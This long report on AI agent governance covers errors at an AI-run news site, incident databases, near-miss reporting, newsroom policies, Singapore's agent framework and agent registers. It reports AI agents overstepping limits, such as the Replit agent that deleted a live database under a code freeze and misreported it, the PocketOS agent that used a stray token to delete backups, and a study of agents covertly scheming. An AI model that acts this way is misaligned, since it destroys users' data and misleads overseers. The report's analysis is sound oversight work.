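The number of corrections is roughly the number of stories, multiplied by the share that contain a material error, multiplied by the share of those errors that somebody catches and the site corrects. Only the first of these numbers is public. Three corrections are compatible with very different values for the other two:

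| Stories with a material error | Errors in 2,000 stories | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 3 | 100% |
| 0.3% | 6 | 50% |
| 2% | 40 | 7.5% |
| 10% | 200 | 1.5% |

Merket told WIRED that he contacts the companies and people in his stories for comment before publication and links to the sources. Both habits should reduce errors, although people had little time to comment in the six minutes before the Black Hat story appeared. But articles average only 126 page views, so few people can spot a mistake, and a company has little reason to report one that flatters it. Readers and companies are unlikely to catch even half of all errors under those conditions, so there are probably more than six, but any specific total, whether 15 or 150, would be a guess.

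A publisher that corrects more errors may just have more people looking for them. Darcy (2025) discusses a New York Times report that AI summaries had introduced errors into at least three dozen article pages at Bloomberg News. That is twelve times RuntimeWire's count, but Bloomberg has a large audience and many journalists who object when a summary misstates their story. Comparing the two error rates would require knowing how many summaries Bloomberg published.

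### An audit that would settle it

To measure RuntimeWire's accuracy, someone other than Merket could choose stories at random and compare every name, date, amount and quote with the original source. The checker should decide beforehand what counts as a material error. A wrong funding total would count, but a misspelled street name probably wouldn't. The sample should include any stories that Merket has corrected or withdrawn.

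A sample of 100 would be too small. If 40 of the 2,000 stories were faulty, the checker would expect to find two in the sample, but would have about a one in eight chance of finding none. With a sample of 300, the checker would expect to find six faulty stories if there were 40 in total, and about one if there were six in total. Finding three or more would suggest the total was 40, and finding fewer would suggest it was six, with about a 5% chance of being misled in either case. At 20 minutes a story, checking 300 would take 100 hours, spread over five months at two stories a day.

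The checker will miss some errors too, and a second checker working separately on the same stories can help estimate how many. Suppose the first finds five errors and the second finds four, with two on both lists. The second caught two of the first's five, or 40%. If it caught the same share of all the errors, its four are 40% of the total, so there are ten errors in all. Together the two have found seven, so about three are still hidden. The estimate will be too low if both checkers tend to miss the same errors, so running the same AI model twice wouldn't work.

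### Accurate stories that Merket withdrew

At start-ups' request, Merket withdrew accurate scoops that his agents had found by searching company websites. "Founder to founder, it's like, I get it," he told WIRED.

An agent can find a half-finished page that a three-person company never meant anyone to see, and publishing it may spoil a launch without telling the public anything it needs to know. An editor might reasonably have held such a story.

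Withdrawing an accurate story after publication is harder to defend. Readers usually take a retraction to mean that a story was false, so people who relied on the report may now doubt it. The practice also makes the correction count even less informative, because a company can ask Merket to withdraw a wrong story too, and if he agrees without checking, the error is never recorded as a correction. It also treats founders who have influence with Merket better than other readers.

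Forkast promises to judge requests from a story's subject by the same standard as requests from any reader. Merket could keep his discretion and still be honest with readers by leaving a short notice in place of each withdrawn story, saying that the company had asked for its removal and that he knew of no errors in it.

### The Washington Post's podcasts

The Washington Post released Your Personal Podcast in December 2025 after receiving bad test results. The tool uses AI hosts to present the paper's journalism as an audio briefing on topics the listener chooses. It isn't clear that the tool is an agent, but it delivers AI-written scripts to the public under the paper's name.

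Tani (2025) obtained the results of the internal review and reported them in *'Iterate through'*. Testers marked each script as a pass or a fail, which for the newsroom meant publishable or not. In three rounds, between 68% and 84% of the scripts failed. The Post had told testers to fail a script if in doubt, so these figures probably overstate the share with serious errors. But the review concluded that further small changes to the prompt were unlikely to help much and could introduce more risk. The product review team recommended releasing the tool anyway, with a label warning of possible errors, and promised to "iterate through the remaining issues".

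*Washington Post's AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* (Tani, 2025) reports that within 48 hours of the podcasts' release, staff had found misattributed and invented quotes, as well as passages that presented a source's opinion as the newspaper's own. Karen Pensiero, the head of standards, told colleagues the errors were "frustrating for all of us". Another editor wrote that a serious newsroom would pull the tool immediately. The newspaper's union also said it was concerned.

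A spokesperson replied that the podcasts were clearly labelled as a beta, or trial version, and that this was how companies developed digital products. That is true of most apps. The Post didn't need a beta to check whether the scripts were accurate, because its testers had already told it, though a beta can be a sensible way to find out whether people want personalised news.

OPB's *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI* (2025) reports that the app also advises listeners to "verify information" against the original articles, which few people will do while driving to work. Personalisation makes corrections difficult because two listeners may hear different scripts. The Post can reach the people who heard a particular false quote only if it records what it played to whom.

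Some people in the newsroom told Tani that a journalist who made such mistakes would be fired. Two months later, Ars Technica fired a journalist for a single article with false quotes.

### Changing the process

After an error, an operator can fix that specific problem or look for the weakness behind it. Anthropic instructed Claude Haiku 4.5 not to log in, open accounts, buy things, give personal data or send anything destructive, but didn't mention ordinary forms. Adding forms to the list would have fixed only that omission, leaving the model free to make other mistakes that nobody had listed.

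Anthropic went further and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It is also changing how it trains its models, and has built software that, according to Bot Mutiny, blocked all the disclosed cases in a test. That result is less reassuring because Anthropic already knew about those cases when it built the software. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification.

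A small operator can't audit itself on that scale, but it can keep a list of its errors. PBS, the American public broadcaster, requires its producers to report significant errors immediately and all others regularly, so that it can monitor trends. The harbour town's site could keep a similar record in a spreadsheet, with a row for each error and columns for what was wrong, when it went out, when somebody noticed it and who noticed it. If the last column contains only readers' names after six months, the site's own checks aren't finding errors.

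## What incident databases record and miss

Public incident databases collect failures from many organisations, so an operator about to connect an agent to a live database can look up what happened to others. The harbour town's spreadsheet of errors would help only that site. People decide what goes into the AI Incident Database. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses language models to do most of the selecting for its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor.

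### How the AI Incident Database works

Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or other document about an event to the AI Incident Database, which encourages submissions even from people who aren't sure the event qualifies. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Editors check that there was a specific event, that an AI system helped cause it, that somebody was harmed or nearly harmed, and that at least one source supports all this. They don't establish whether the source is right. If a researcher demonstrates a weakness but nobody has been harmed, editors file it as an "issue".

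Each incident has one number. Later articles, lawsuits and official findings about the same event go under that number as further reports.

An event qualifies as a near harm only if something independent of the system prevented the damage. It qualifies if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down. Atherton and McGregor's definition of a system can include its human operators and workflows, so a bad refund probably wouldn't qualify if an employee at the lamp shop refused it at the approval gate. They also normally exclude faulty legal drafts that somebody catches before use, so they would probably leave out a false news item that the morning editor caught. The database therefore includes cases where an approval gate failed, but very few where one worked.

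### How the OECD's monitor works

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor has worked since November 2024. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. For example, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if the models label two of its three articles as hazards.

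Another model writes the summary from three of the articles, and each entry labels it "AI generated". The model also compares the event with the ten most similar entries to decide whether to merge them. The OECD says it doesn't independently verify the news reports. It gives two different averages, 10 and 30, for the number of incidents and hazards the monitor finds each day.

The OECD defines an incident as involving actual harm and a hazard as something that could plausibly lead to harm. Suppose a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a scammer who has cloned a relative's voice. The AI Incident Database would count this as an incident, but the OECD would call it a hazard, so their incident totals aren't comparable.

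The OECD's incident monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the organization warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. Its entry on the invented quotes in Ars Technica is titled *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published*. That title is based on the firing, which the AI Incident Database would treat as a response to the original incident.

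AIAAIC, an independent repository, accepts controversies about AI as well as incidents. The AI Incident Tracker at MIT takes its cases from the AI Incident Database. The database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* explains that the tracker uses a language model to reclassify the cases and rate the severity of the harm.

### The Replit deletion in both databases

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* covers the deletion of Jason Lemkin's database and links to five news reports. The OECD's monitor lists the same event as *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*.

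| | AI Incident Database | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Lists Replit as developer and deployer, and Lemkin and his company only as harmed parties | Names Lemkin as the user |
| Permissions | Nothing | Nothing |
| Approval step | Mentions repeated instructions not to make changes, but no gate | Mentions explicit instructions, but no gate |
| Remedy | Mentions a delayed recovery, with no details of the fix | Nothing, and describes the data loss as permanent |

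Lemkin operated the agent, so he also seems to fit Atherton and McGregor's definition of a deployer, which includes anyone who operated or intentionally used the system. Listing him only as a victim makes the deletion look entirely like Replit's failure.

The OECD's entry wrongly describes Lemkin's data loss as permanent, although he got the data back. The monitor writes each summary when it adds the event, which may be why the entry doesn't mention the recovery. Its entry on PocketOS, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, also omits the recovery of the data, and it lists real estate among the affected industries. The model seems to have misclassified the phrase "rental management platform", which referred to car rentals.

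*Replit AI Agent Deletes Codebase and Lies About It* (The Cyber Express, 2025), one of the five linked reports, cites a Replit spokesperson who said that developers had to configure the separation of databases themselves before the company made it automatic. If so, Lemkin could have protected the live data. The summaries omit this useful detail about Replit's remedy.

Even with all five reports, a governance researcher would still need to know:

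- whether Replit's set-up process told users that the agent could change live data
- what Lemkin and the agent wrote between the freeze and the deletion, and which commands the agent ran
- whether the software showed him any of those commands first
- how long the recovery took and what it cost
- whether anyone outside Replit has tested the fix
- how many other customers had the same set-up and lost nothing

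Replit's logs probably contain many of the answers. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that voluntary databases usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

Experiments can test whether newer agents would make the same mistake. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated ten destructive incidents and ran two commercial coding agents through them with approval prompts switched off. In three sessions each of the recreated Replit incident, both agents asked for permission under the code freeze and neither did any harm. But in another recreated incident, both deleted files in every session because neither noticed a placeholder that passed the user's own check that the files were intact. Three sessions are too few to show that an agent is safe, but the number of attempts is at least known in an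 experiment.

### Studies that count agent incidents

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) began with 3,754 records from AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database. They searched for agent product names, an "agentic" tag, and titles containing "agent" or "bot", then read the sources behind 950 candidates. They kept 695 incidents in which a deployed agent had failed someone who used or encountered it.

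Wang and colleagues define agents broadly enough to include Alexa speakers and companion chatbots. In 242 of the incidents the system had high autonomy, meaning it took the lead while the user delegated, approved or watched. They sorted the failures into 12 types and found all of them at both high and low autonomy. The most common type, with 261 cases, was an agent going beyond what the user thought they had delegated. The split between high and low autonomy was most uneven in failures that people could see but had no real chance to stop, with high autonomy in 54 of 60 cases.

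As a check, they screened 280 of the records their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. If the same share applies to all 2,775 such records, the search missed about 230 incidents, a third as many as it found.

For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 records from a wider range of sources, including security advisories and research demonstrations. Their employer sells agent-security products, but they are careful about what they conclude from the numbers. A generative AI agent acted in 336 of the records, and 81 of those (24%) involved actual harm. Of the full 487, 92 had no attacker, and 87 of those 92 involved harm. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) examined 547 confirmed failures from GitHub issue trackers and similarly found that the most consequential ones arose during ordinary tasks, as happened at Replit and PocketOS.

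The records are weak evidence that approval gates prevent harm. Harm occurred in 8% of the records about agents that needed approval and 54% of those about fully autonomous agents, but 23 of the 25 records about approval-gated agents came from people reporting vulnerabilities or demonstrating attacks, who rarely harm anyone. The other two came from real use, and both involved harm. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't describe how any safeguard performed.

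Trends depend just as heavily on the sources. *The CASE Framework* (2026) analysed 62 agent failures, 37 from 2025 and only 11 from the first seven months of 2026. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) looked for AI systems covertly pursuing goals their users didn't want. According to oracore.dev's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026*, the study found 698 incidents in transcripts posted on X between October 2025 and March 2026, with a 4.9-fold rise over the period.

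One count seems to be falling while the other is rising fast. Each of the 62 failures needed a detailed account, which can take months to appear, while an incident on X only needed a user to post a transcript. Neither count shows whether agents are becoming more or less reliable.

### Why the counts can't give a failure rate

Researchers can't calculate a reliable failure rate because they would have to divide the number of failures by the number of agents in use or tasks attempted, and nobody has a reliable figure for either. Ten reported database deletions would mean a rate of one in a thousand if agents worked on 10,000 databases, but one in a million if they worked on ten million.

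The 698 incidents on X are about 0.4% of the more than 180,000 transcripts in the study. This percentage is not a reliable failure rate because people chose which transcripts to post, and they are more likely to share an agent's strange behaviour than a routine bug fix.

The number of failures is uncertain too, because much of what enters a database depends on press coverage. Lemkin is a well-known investor, and reporters wrote about his posts within days. If the retired teacher's agent publishes the wrong bus times, no newspaper will cover it. Atherton and McGregor expect prominent companies, wealthy countries and English-language reports to be overrepresented. A few prolific publishers can also skew the figures. When Kumar and colleagues removed their ten largest sources, the share of records with actual harm rose from 24% to 40%.

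Comparing databases doesn't show how many incidents they miss. Wang and colleagues compared incidents with "agent" in the title and found that only six of 30 appeared in both AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database. The two-checker method that could estimate RuntimeWire's hidden errors wouldn't work here, because both databases rely largely on public reports and would both miss an incident that a company keeps secret.

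Records kept whether or not something went wrong are a better basis for estimating a failure rate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites Tang and colleagues' study of 20,574 real coding sessions. Researchers can calculate what share of these sessions went badly, though the result may not apply to developers outside the sample.

### Near misses and the aviation model

Companies have little reason to publish a near miss, since it could worry customers who would otherwise never hear of it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI. The EU AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, but defines them mainly by harm that has already happened. California's SB 53 covers some dangerous events before anyone is hurt, but only at developers of the most advanced models. Neither law would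 require the lamp shop to report a near miss.

Aviation safety systems collect reports of near misses from the people involved. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), NASA runs a confidential reporting system for the US aviation regulator, and the US offers limited immunity from enforcement to encourage voluntary reports. EU aviation law combines mandatory and voluntary reporting, removes identifying details and protects people who report honest mistakes. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites this law as evidence that a duty to report can coexist with protection for the person reporting.

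A similar scheme for agents could have helped PocketOS. If another customer of its hosting company had earlier caught an agent about to delete a live database with a token meant for web domains, that customer could have reported it in confidence, and an independent body could have warned the host's other customers without naming anyone. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues for keeping such investigators separate from both operators and regulators, because operators may otherwise suppress reports and regulators may politicise them. The scheme still wouldn't show how often agents fail. NASA warns that its own reports can't be used to estimate how often incidents happen.

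Legal exposure is a serious obstacle to reporting near misses. Even if a regulator grants immunity, a customer can still sue. Under California's AB 316, an operator can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, but a near-miss report from a month earlier would badly weaken that defence. A law could keep such reports out of court, but it would deprive injured people of evidence. Immunity also gives a shopkeeper less reason to report than it gives a pilot, because a pilot could otherwise lose a licence.

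Removing names may not be enough to protect an operator. Anyone who follows the news would recognize PocketOS in a report about a car rental software company that lost its database in nine seconds. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends broad categories instead of written accounts, with enough reports in each category to hide individual companies. But a category such as "excessive permissions" would have left out the most useful detail, that a token for managing web domains could delete storage.

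The time spent on reporting matters most to small operators. If an employee at the lamp shop refuses two bad refunds a week and spends 20 minutes reporting each one, the reports take about 35 hours a year, and somebody also has to read them. Sidhu and colleagues describe the argument for mandatory reporting of every incident and near miss, which is that minor harms can add up to a serious one. They also acknowledge the burden on reporters and authorities.

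A lighter scheme could ask small operators to report only when an agent nearly did something they couldn't undo. Wang and colleagues identify the facts that current databases lack, including how independently the agent was working, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether there was a checkpoint, and whether anyone could reverse the result. The provider's software could fill in many of these from the action log, and the operator would add a sentence about what went wrong. The operator should be able to send the report without the provider's approval, because the provider may not want others to read about its product's failures.

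## What written policies on agents say

An employee can report that an agent nearly exceeded its limits only if someone has written those limits down. Many AI policies don't include them. Newsroom policies mostly cover staff use of AI tools. More detailed rules come from governments, larger companies and volunteer projects that have to deal with other people's bots.

### Newsroom policies

OPB, the public broadcaster in Oregon, requires journalists and editors to review, verify and approve all AI-generated or AI-assisted material before publication. Laura Zelenko, who heads editorial standards at Bloomberg News, described similar principles in *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026), a set of interviews in the Columbia Journalism Review. Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* is a short text that newsrooms can adapt and show to readers.

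| | OPB | Bloomberg News, as Zelenko describes it | Poynter's template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | Journalists, for every story | Each journalist, for every word they publish | Journalists, for everything the newsroom publishes |
| Permitted tasks | Research, transcription and data analysis, but no editorial decisions | Analysing data, research and routine tasks, but not writing or editing a story from scratch | Summaries, transcription, translation, finding patterns in data, and anything the newsroom adds |
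| Approval | Journalists and editors check everything first | A person oversees everything before publication | Staff try to verify everything, but some output may appear unread |
| Disclosure | What AI did, whenever the public sees the result | A clear label for significant use | An explanation if AI played a major role |
| Logs | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Errors | No separate procedure for AI | No separate procedure for AI | Regular monitoring, and tools that staff can turn off |

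These policies were evidently written for a journalist who uses a tool and checks the result. The Ars Technica rule that Benj Edwards broke was similar. CJR reports that most newsrooms with AI policies ban generative AI for writing and for creating images, so they have had little reason to plan for an agent that writes stories overnight.

None of the three texts assigns an agent an owner. That hardly matters for a transcription tool, because everybody knows whose interview it was. But if the harbour town's agent drafts items at night, a rule that journalists are responsible could refer to either of the site's two journalists, and each may assume the other is checking.

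OPB's privacy rule has a similar gap. Staff may not upload unpublished reporting, reporters' notes or interview transcripts to public AI systems, but an agent with a login to the publishing system could read every unpublished draft there without anybody uploading one.

Rules on logs are missing from the published policies but may exist in internal ones. Anika Collier Navaroli, who directs a journalism ethics centre at Columbia University, told CJR that organisations often have one policy for the public and more detailed rules for employees.

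Poynter's template is the only one of the three that allows output nobody has read, such as a chatbot's answers. A newsroom that adopts the template promises that such tools have clear safeguards and are "trained on verified material", and that editors monitor them regularly.

Newsrooms with chatbots need some exception like this. Martin Schori, the former director of AI at the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, told CJR that its chatbot had answered seven or eight million questions, more than any newsroom could read in advance. He said no reader had emailed about it. That suggests readers don't mind the chatbot, but it is weak evidence that its answers are accurate. If one answer in a thousand were wrong, the chatbot would have given at least 7,000 wrong answers, and most of the readers who got them couldn't have known.

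A newsroom could stretch Poynter's exception to cover articles, since Poynter gives chatbots only as an example. But the exception's conditions are too loose for articles, because they don't specify who monitors the output, how much of it they read or what would make them turn the tool off. A small newsroom that rents a model also can't control what the provider trained the model on, only which articles it draws on when it answers. In the EU, articles published without a person reading them first would need a label under Article 50. AI-run sites have had to be more specific. RCTV, for example, lists the stories that a person must read before publication.

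Reuters has a procedure that would suit agents better. Jane Barrett, its head of product, told CJR that a committee chaired by the editor-in-chief meets monthly, tests tools against the agency's standards before approving them, and can always switch them off. A senior editor is also responsible for keeping the guidance up to date. Two journalists could follow a version of this procedure in half an hour a month.

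### Singapore's framework and company practice

Singapore's government launched guidance specifically for agents in January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind in the world. The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), came out in May after comments from more than 60 companies. IMDA regulates media and digital technology in Singapore, but the framework is only advisory.

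IMDA differs from the newsrooms most on approval. It considers constant human oversight of every agent impractical at scale, so it recommends that a person approve only actions that are irreversible or high-stakes, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, or unusual, such as opening a database the agent doesn't normally use. If nobody is available to approve such an action, the software should block it.

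The framework includes companies' accounts of how they run their own agents. These accounts are less complete than an internal handbook, but they show how companies apply the advice.

Dayos, which sells AI automation, uses an agent for its employees' IT requests. The company scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent handles 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer once the employee has confirmed the proposed action. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, it proposes a fix and an engineer has to approve it. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

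A small firm could score its own agent's tasks this way in an afternoon. However, Dayos classes access requests as fully reversible, which seems wrong. The company can take back someone's access to the payroll folder, but that person will still know what everyone earns. The employee who confirms the action is also the one who wanted the access, so they have no reason to object. A Dayos reviewer audits a sample of these requests biweekly and might catch the mistake, but only after the damage is done. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rate.

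Dayos records the agent's reasoning and a confidence score for each automated action. The reviewer should look at the action first because, as IMDA warns, the reasoning may not describe it accurately.

PwC Singapore assigns ownership more clearly. It uses three agents to draft sections of internal reports, and a "use case owner" is accountable for responsible use and human oversight. Other teams advise on risk and maintain the software, which includes checking for changes to the model. The specialist who uses a draft must review it. In a six-person company, one employee would probably hold most of these roles. Listing them separately would still help, because model changes are easy to overlook if nobody is assigned to check for them.

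Business Insider has a simpler arrangement, in which each team leader is responsible for choosing and adopting the automations that suit the team, according to company plans that Talking Biz News published. Each new automation therefore has an owner from the first day, but the owner is also the person who chose it.

Most companies in the framework use their approval gates to check an agent's actions. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company with 26 agents, also has employees vet messages from outsiders before they reach Howard, an agent that answers questions about the company. Such vetting would probably have stopped the forged board minutes that fooled the Wall Street Journal's vending machine. To do the same, the lamp shop would need an employee to read every complaint, which would take up much of the time the agent saves.

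IMDA recommends telling customers at the point of contact that they are dealing with an agent, what it may do, and which person to contact if something goes wrong. It also recommends logs that nobody can delete. It advises OpenClaw users to keep the software off any main computer that holds sensitive data and not to leave it unsupervised for long. MJ Rathbun's operator followed the first part of this advice to OpenClaw users but not the second.

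### American standards work

American guidance is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a project at NIST, the US standards agency, on giving agents identities of their own. Much of the paper consists of questions, including how to give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do, and how to connect an agent's actions to the person who authorised them.

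The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to a conference listing, Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST's cybersecurity centre is still inviting comments on the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. (NIST now writes "SI", for super intelligence, where it used to write "AI".) The centre plans to produce a practical guide based on commercially available products.

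NIST already holds that an agent needs its own identifier and credentials, tied to its operator's identity. Such a link would have helped Scott Shambaugh find out who ran MJ Rathbun. But Booth and colleagues limited the first stage of the project to agents inside companies and postponed work on unknown agents from outside.

In October NIST and two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but say they may also apply to those who deploy such agents. Some would take a small operator little effort, such as giving outsiders a way to report problems and checking that the limits on an agent work before restarting it after an incident. The agencies also advise designing security on the assumption that agents will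 frequently find and exploit gaps, as PocketOS's agent did with the stray token.

The agencies define an incident more narrowly than a shop would want. They count only significant actions that break the operator's rules and that nobody instructed the agent to take. If an outsider tricks the agent, the agencies treat its actions as instructed, so the Journal's free PlayStation wouldn't be an incident. The lamp shop should record these cases too, because it loses the money either way.

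None of this is binding, but the law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks often influence what supervisors expect and what buyers ask for. A small software company may first see them in a questionnaire from a large customer.

### An agent register

An agent register has an entry for every agent an organisation runs. IMDA recommends that each agent have a unique identity and an accountable person, and that one central system track all agents and their permissions. Otherwise old agents can keep running, or keep their access, after everyone has forgotten them. A large company would need software for this, but the lamp shop could use a spreadsheet. The entry below is invented, and its fields draw on IMDA's advice on identity, approval, logs and changes.

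| Field | Purpose | Entry for the lamp shop's refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Name and accounts | Shows which actions were the agent's | "Returns agent", with its own logins for orders, payments and email |
| Accountable owner | Gives customers and staff a person to go to | Marian Pell, shop manager, or Owen Tate on Pell's days off |
| Acts for | Separates work for the firm from work for one employee | The shop |
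| Task | Stops people from quietly adding other jobs | Complaints about goods damaged in delivery, with all others going to staff |
| Model and provider | Helps explain a sudden change in behaviour | Model version, provider's name and date of the last change |
| Permissions | Records what the agent can technically do | Read orders and stock, refund up to £50 an order and £300 a day, send email from the returns address |
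| Keys | Makes it possible to find and cancel them | One payment key, held by the shop's software, expiring on 31 March 2027 |
| Approval gate | Sets out what waits, and for whom | An employee opens the order and photo before approving a refund, and unanswered requests wait |
| Disclosure | Tells customers what they are dealing with | Each email states at the top that an AI system wrote it for the shop, and gives Pell's phone number |
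| Action log | Lets somebody reconstruct a mistake | Each request, its result, the approver and the time, stored where the agent can't change it |
| Stopping and undoing | Saves time in an emergency | Any employee may cancel the payment key, and Pell contacts customers about wrong refunds |
| Next review | Keeps the entry accurate | 1 February 2027, or after any wrong refund, new tool, model change or new returns policy |

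The permissions field is the easiest to get wrong. PocketOS would have filled it in wrongly, because nobody there knew what its domain token could do. In its OpenClaw advice, IMDA recommends attempting forbidden actions before deployment to check that the restrictions work. Pell could log in as the agent and try to refund £51 to her own card. If the refund goes through, the entry is wrong.

IMDA also advises that people shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. At the lamp shop, a Saturday assistant who isn't allowed to issue refunds shouldn't be able to set up an agent that can.

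A hobbyist with one agent needs only a few of these fields. The retired teacher could write them on an index card, and filling in the permissions would probably reveal the agent's access to the email account and the saved bank card.

### Rules for other people's agents

Matplotlib and Wikipedia need a different kind of policy because they receive work from agents that other people run. They can't inspect an agent's permissions or prompt, so their rules apply to the person running it and to the work it submits.

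Matplotlib's contributor guide lets people use AI tools on code if they fully understand the change and can explain why it is an improvement. A volunteer reviewing the code can then ask questions and expect answers from someone who has thought about it. An agent working alone can't meet this requirement, even if its code is good.

The rule protects the volunteers' time, which is scarcer than code now that an agent can produce a plausible change in minutes. It's hard to enforce against people who lie, since they can have a chatbot write the explanation too. It also couldn't prevent MJ Rathbun's attack, because matplotlib's maintainers control only what goes into the project.

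Wikipedia's rules for bots long predate language models. On the English-language edition, anyone who wants to run a bot generally has to file a public request describing its task. Other editors can comment, and the Bot Approvals Group, a group of volunteers with experience of bots, decides whether to approve it. The group usually authorises a short trial, often of a few dozen edits, and checks the results before giving full approval. An operator who later wants the bot to do something substantially different has to apply again.

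An approved bot has its own account, normally with "bot" in the name, and its user page identifies the operator. The operator is responsible for the bot's edits, must repair any damage it causes, and must answer other editors' questions promptly and politely. Administrators can block a bot without the operator's consent if it runs without approval or does anything outside its approved task.

Much of this would work at a small firm. The lamp shop can give its agent a separate account, write down the task, run a trial and make one person responsible for correcting mistakes. To copy the power to block, it can let every employee cancel the agent's payment key. That matters because an owner may be slow to stop an agent, as MJ Rathbun's operator was.

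A trial is a weaker test of an agent than of a traditional bot, which follows fixed steps. An agent that handles 50 refunds without a mistake could still have an error rate of almost 6%, even if later complaints resemble those in the trial. At five refunds a day, that would mean a wrong refund every three or four days. The shop should keep checking after the trial ends.

A small firm can't copy Wikipedia's independent reviewers or its many volunteers who watch for bad edits. Pell would write the request, approve it and run the trial herself. She could ask a colleague who doesn't use the agent to read the trial's results, or swap reviews with another shopkeeper. Anyone can undo a bad edit on Wikipedia, but a refund is harder to reverse, so the shop needs a stricter check before a refund than Wikipedia needs before an edit.

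### Whether people follow the rules

A written policy doesn't prevent errors by itself. When Ars Technica retracted an article with invented quotes, it acknowledged that it had covered the risks of relying on AI for years and that its written policy reflected them. A Wisconsin State Journal journalist lost their job after a story included a business, its owner and a quote that AI had made up, according to CJR. Bloomberg News requires human oversight of everything it publishes, but errors from AI summaries reached its article pages.

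Tav Klitgaard, who runs the Danish news company Zetland, says of its own policy, "I doubt anyone ever looks at it." He thinks shared habits and ethics matter more, and prefers principles to rules because rules go out of date. That may be right for a newsroom whose staff talk to each other every day, but an agent doesn't pick up habits from colleagues. A principle such as "be careful with customers' money" also leaves "careful" open to interpretation, while a £50 limit in the payment software sets a fixed maximum.

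Other newsrooms do more to make their policies known. Reuters requires everybody to take updated AI training each year. Tess Jeffers of the Wall Street Journal told CJR that explaining the guidelines in person and having colleagues show how they use AI worked better than handing out a list. Neither newsroom gives figures on whether staff break the rules less often as a result.

Surveys can show roughly how many organisations have rules. Finland's statistics office found that at most about half of the enterprises using AI had documented anything. This is among the more useful findings because the office is a public body with nothing to sell. CNTI's *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism*, a research review, concludes that AI guidance is still not universal in newsrooms. It adds that existing policies are poorly equipped to deal with subtle biases in tools from other companies.

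Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* describes some newsrooms where journalists use tools such as ChatGPT with no formal policy, often because nobody has the time or money to write one. It also cites the FT Strategies and WAN-IFRA survey as finding that 57% of newsrooms had no AI representation in their organisations. That figure seems to combine newsrooms with no dedicated AI lead and those where executives outside the newsroom were responsible. If so, the share with nobody in charge is closer to a third.

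These figures cover AI in general, so they don't show how many organisations have rules for agents or how often employees ignore those rules. Employees may also be reluctant to admit in a survey that they broke a rule.

An operator can check its own compliance more directly, because agents and the software around them leave records. IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject an agent's actions and how long they take to decide. The lamp shop's register requires an employee to open the order and the photo before approving a refund, so Pell can simply compare the approvals with the order system's records. If an employee approved 20 refunds last week but opened only six of the orders, the shop isn't following its policy.
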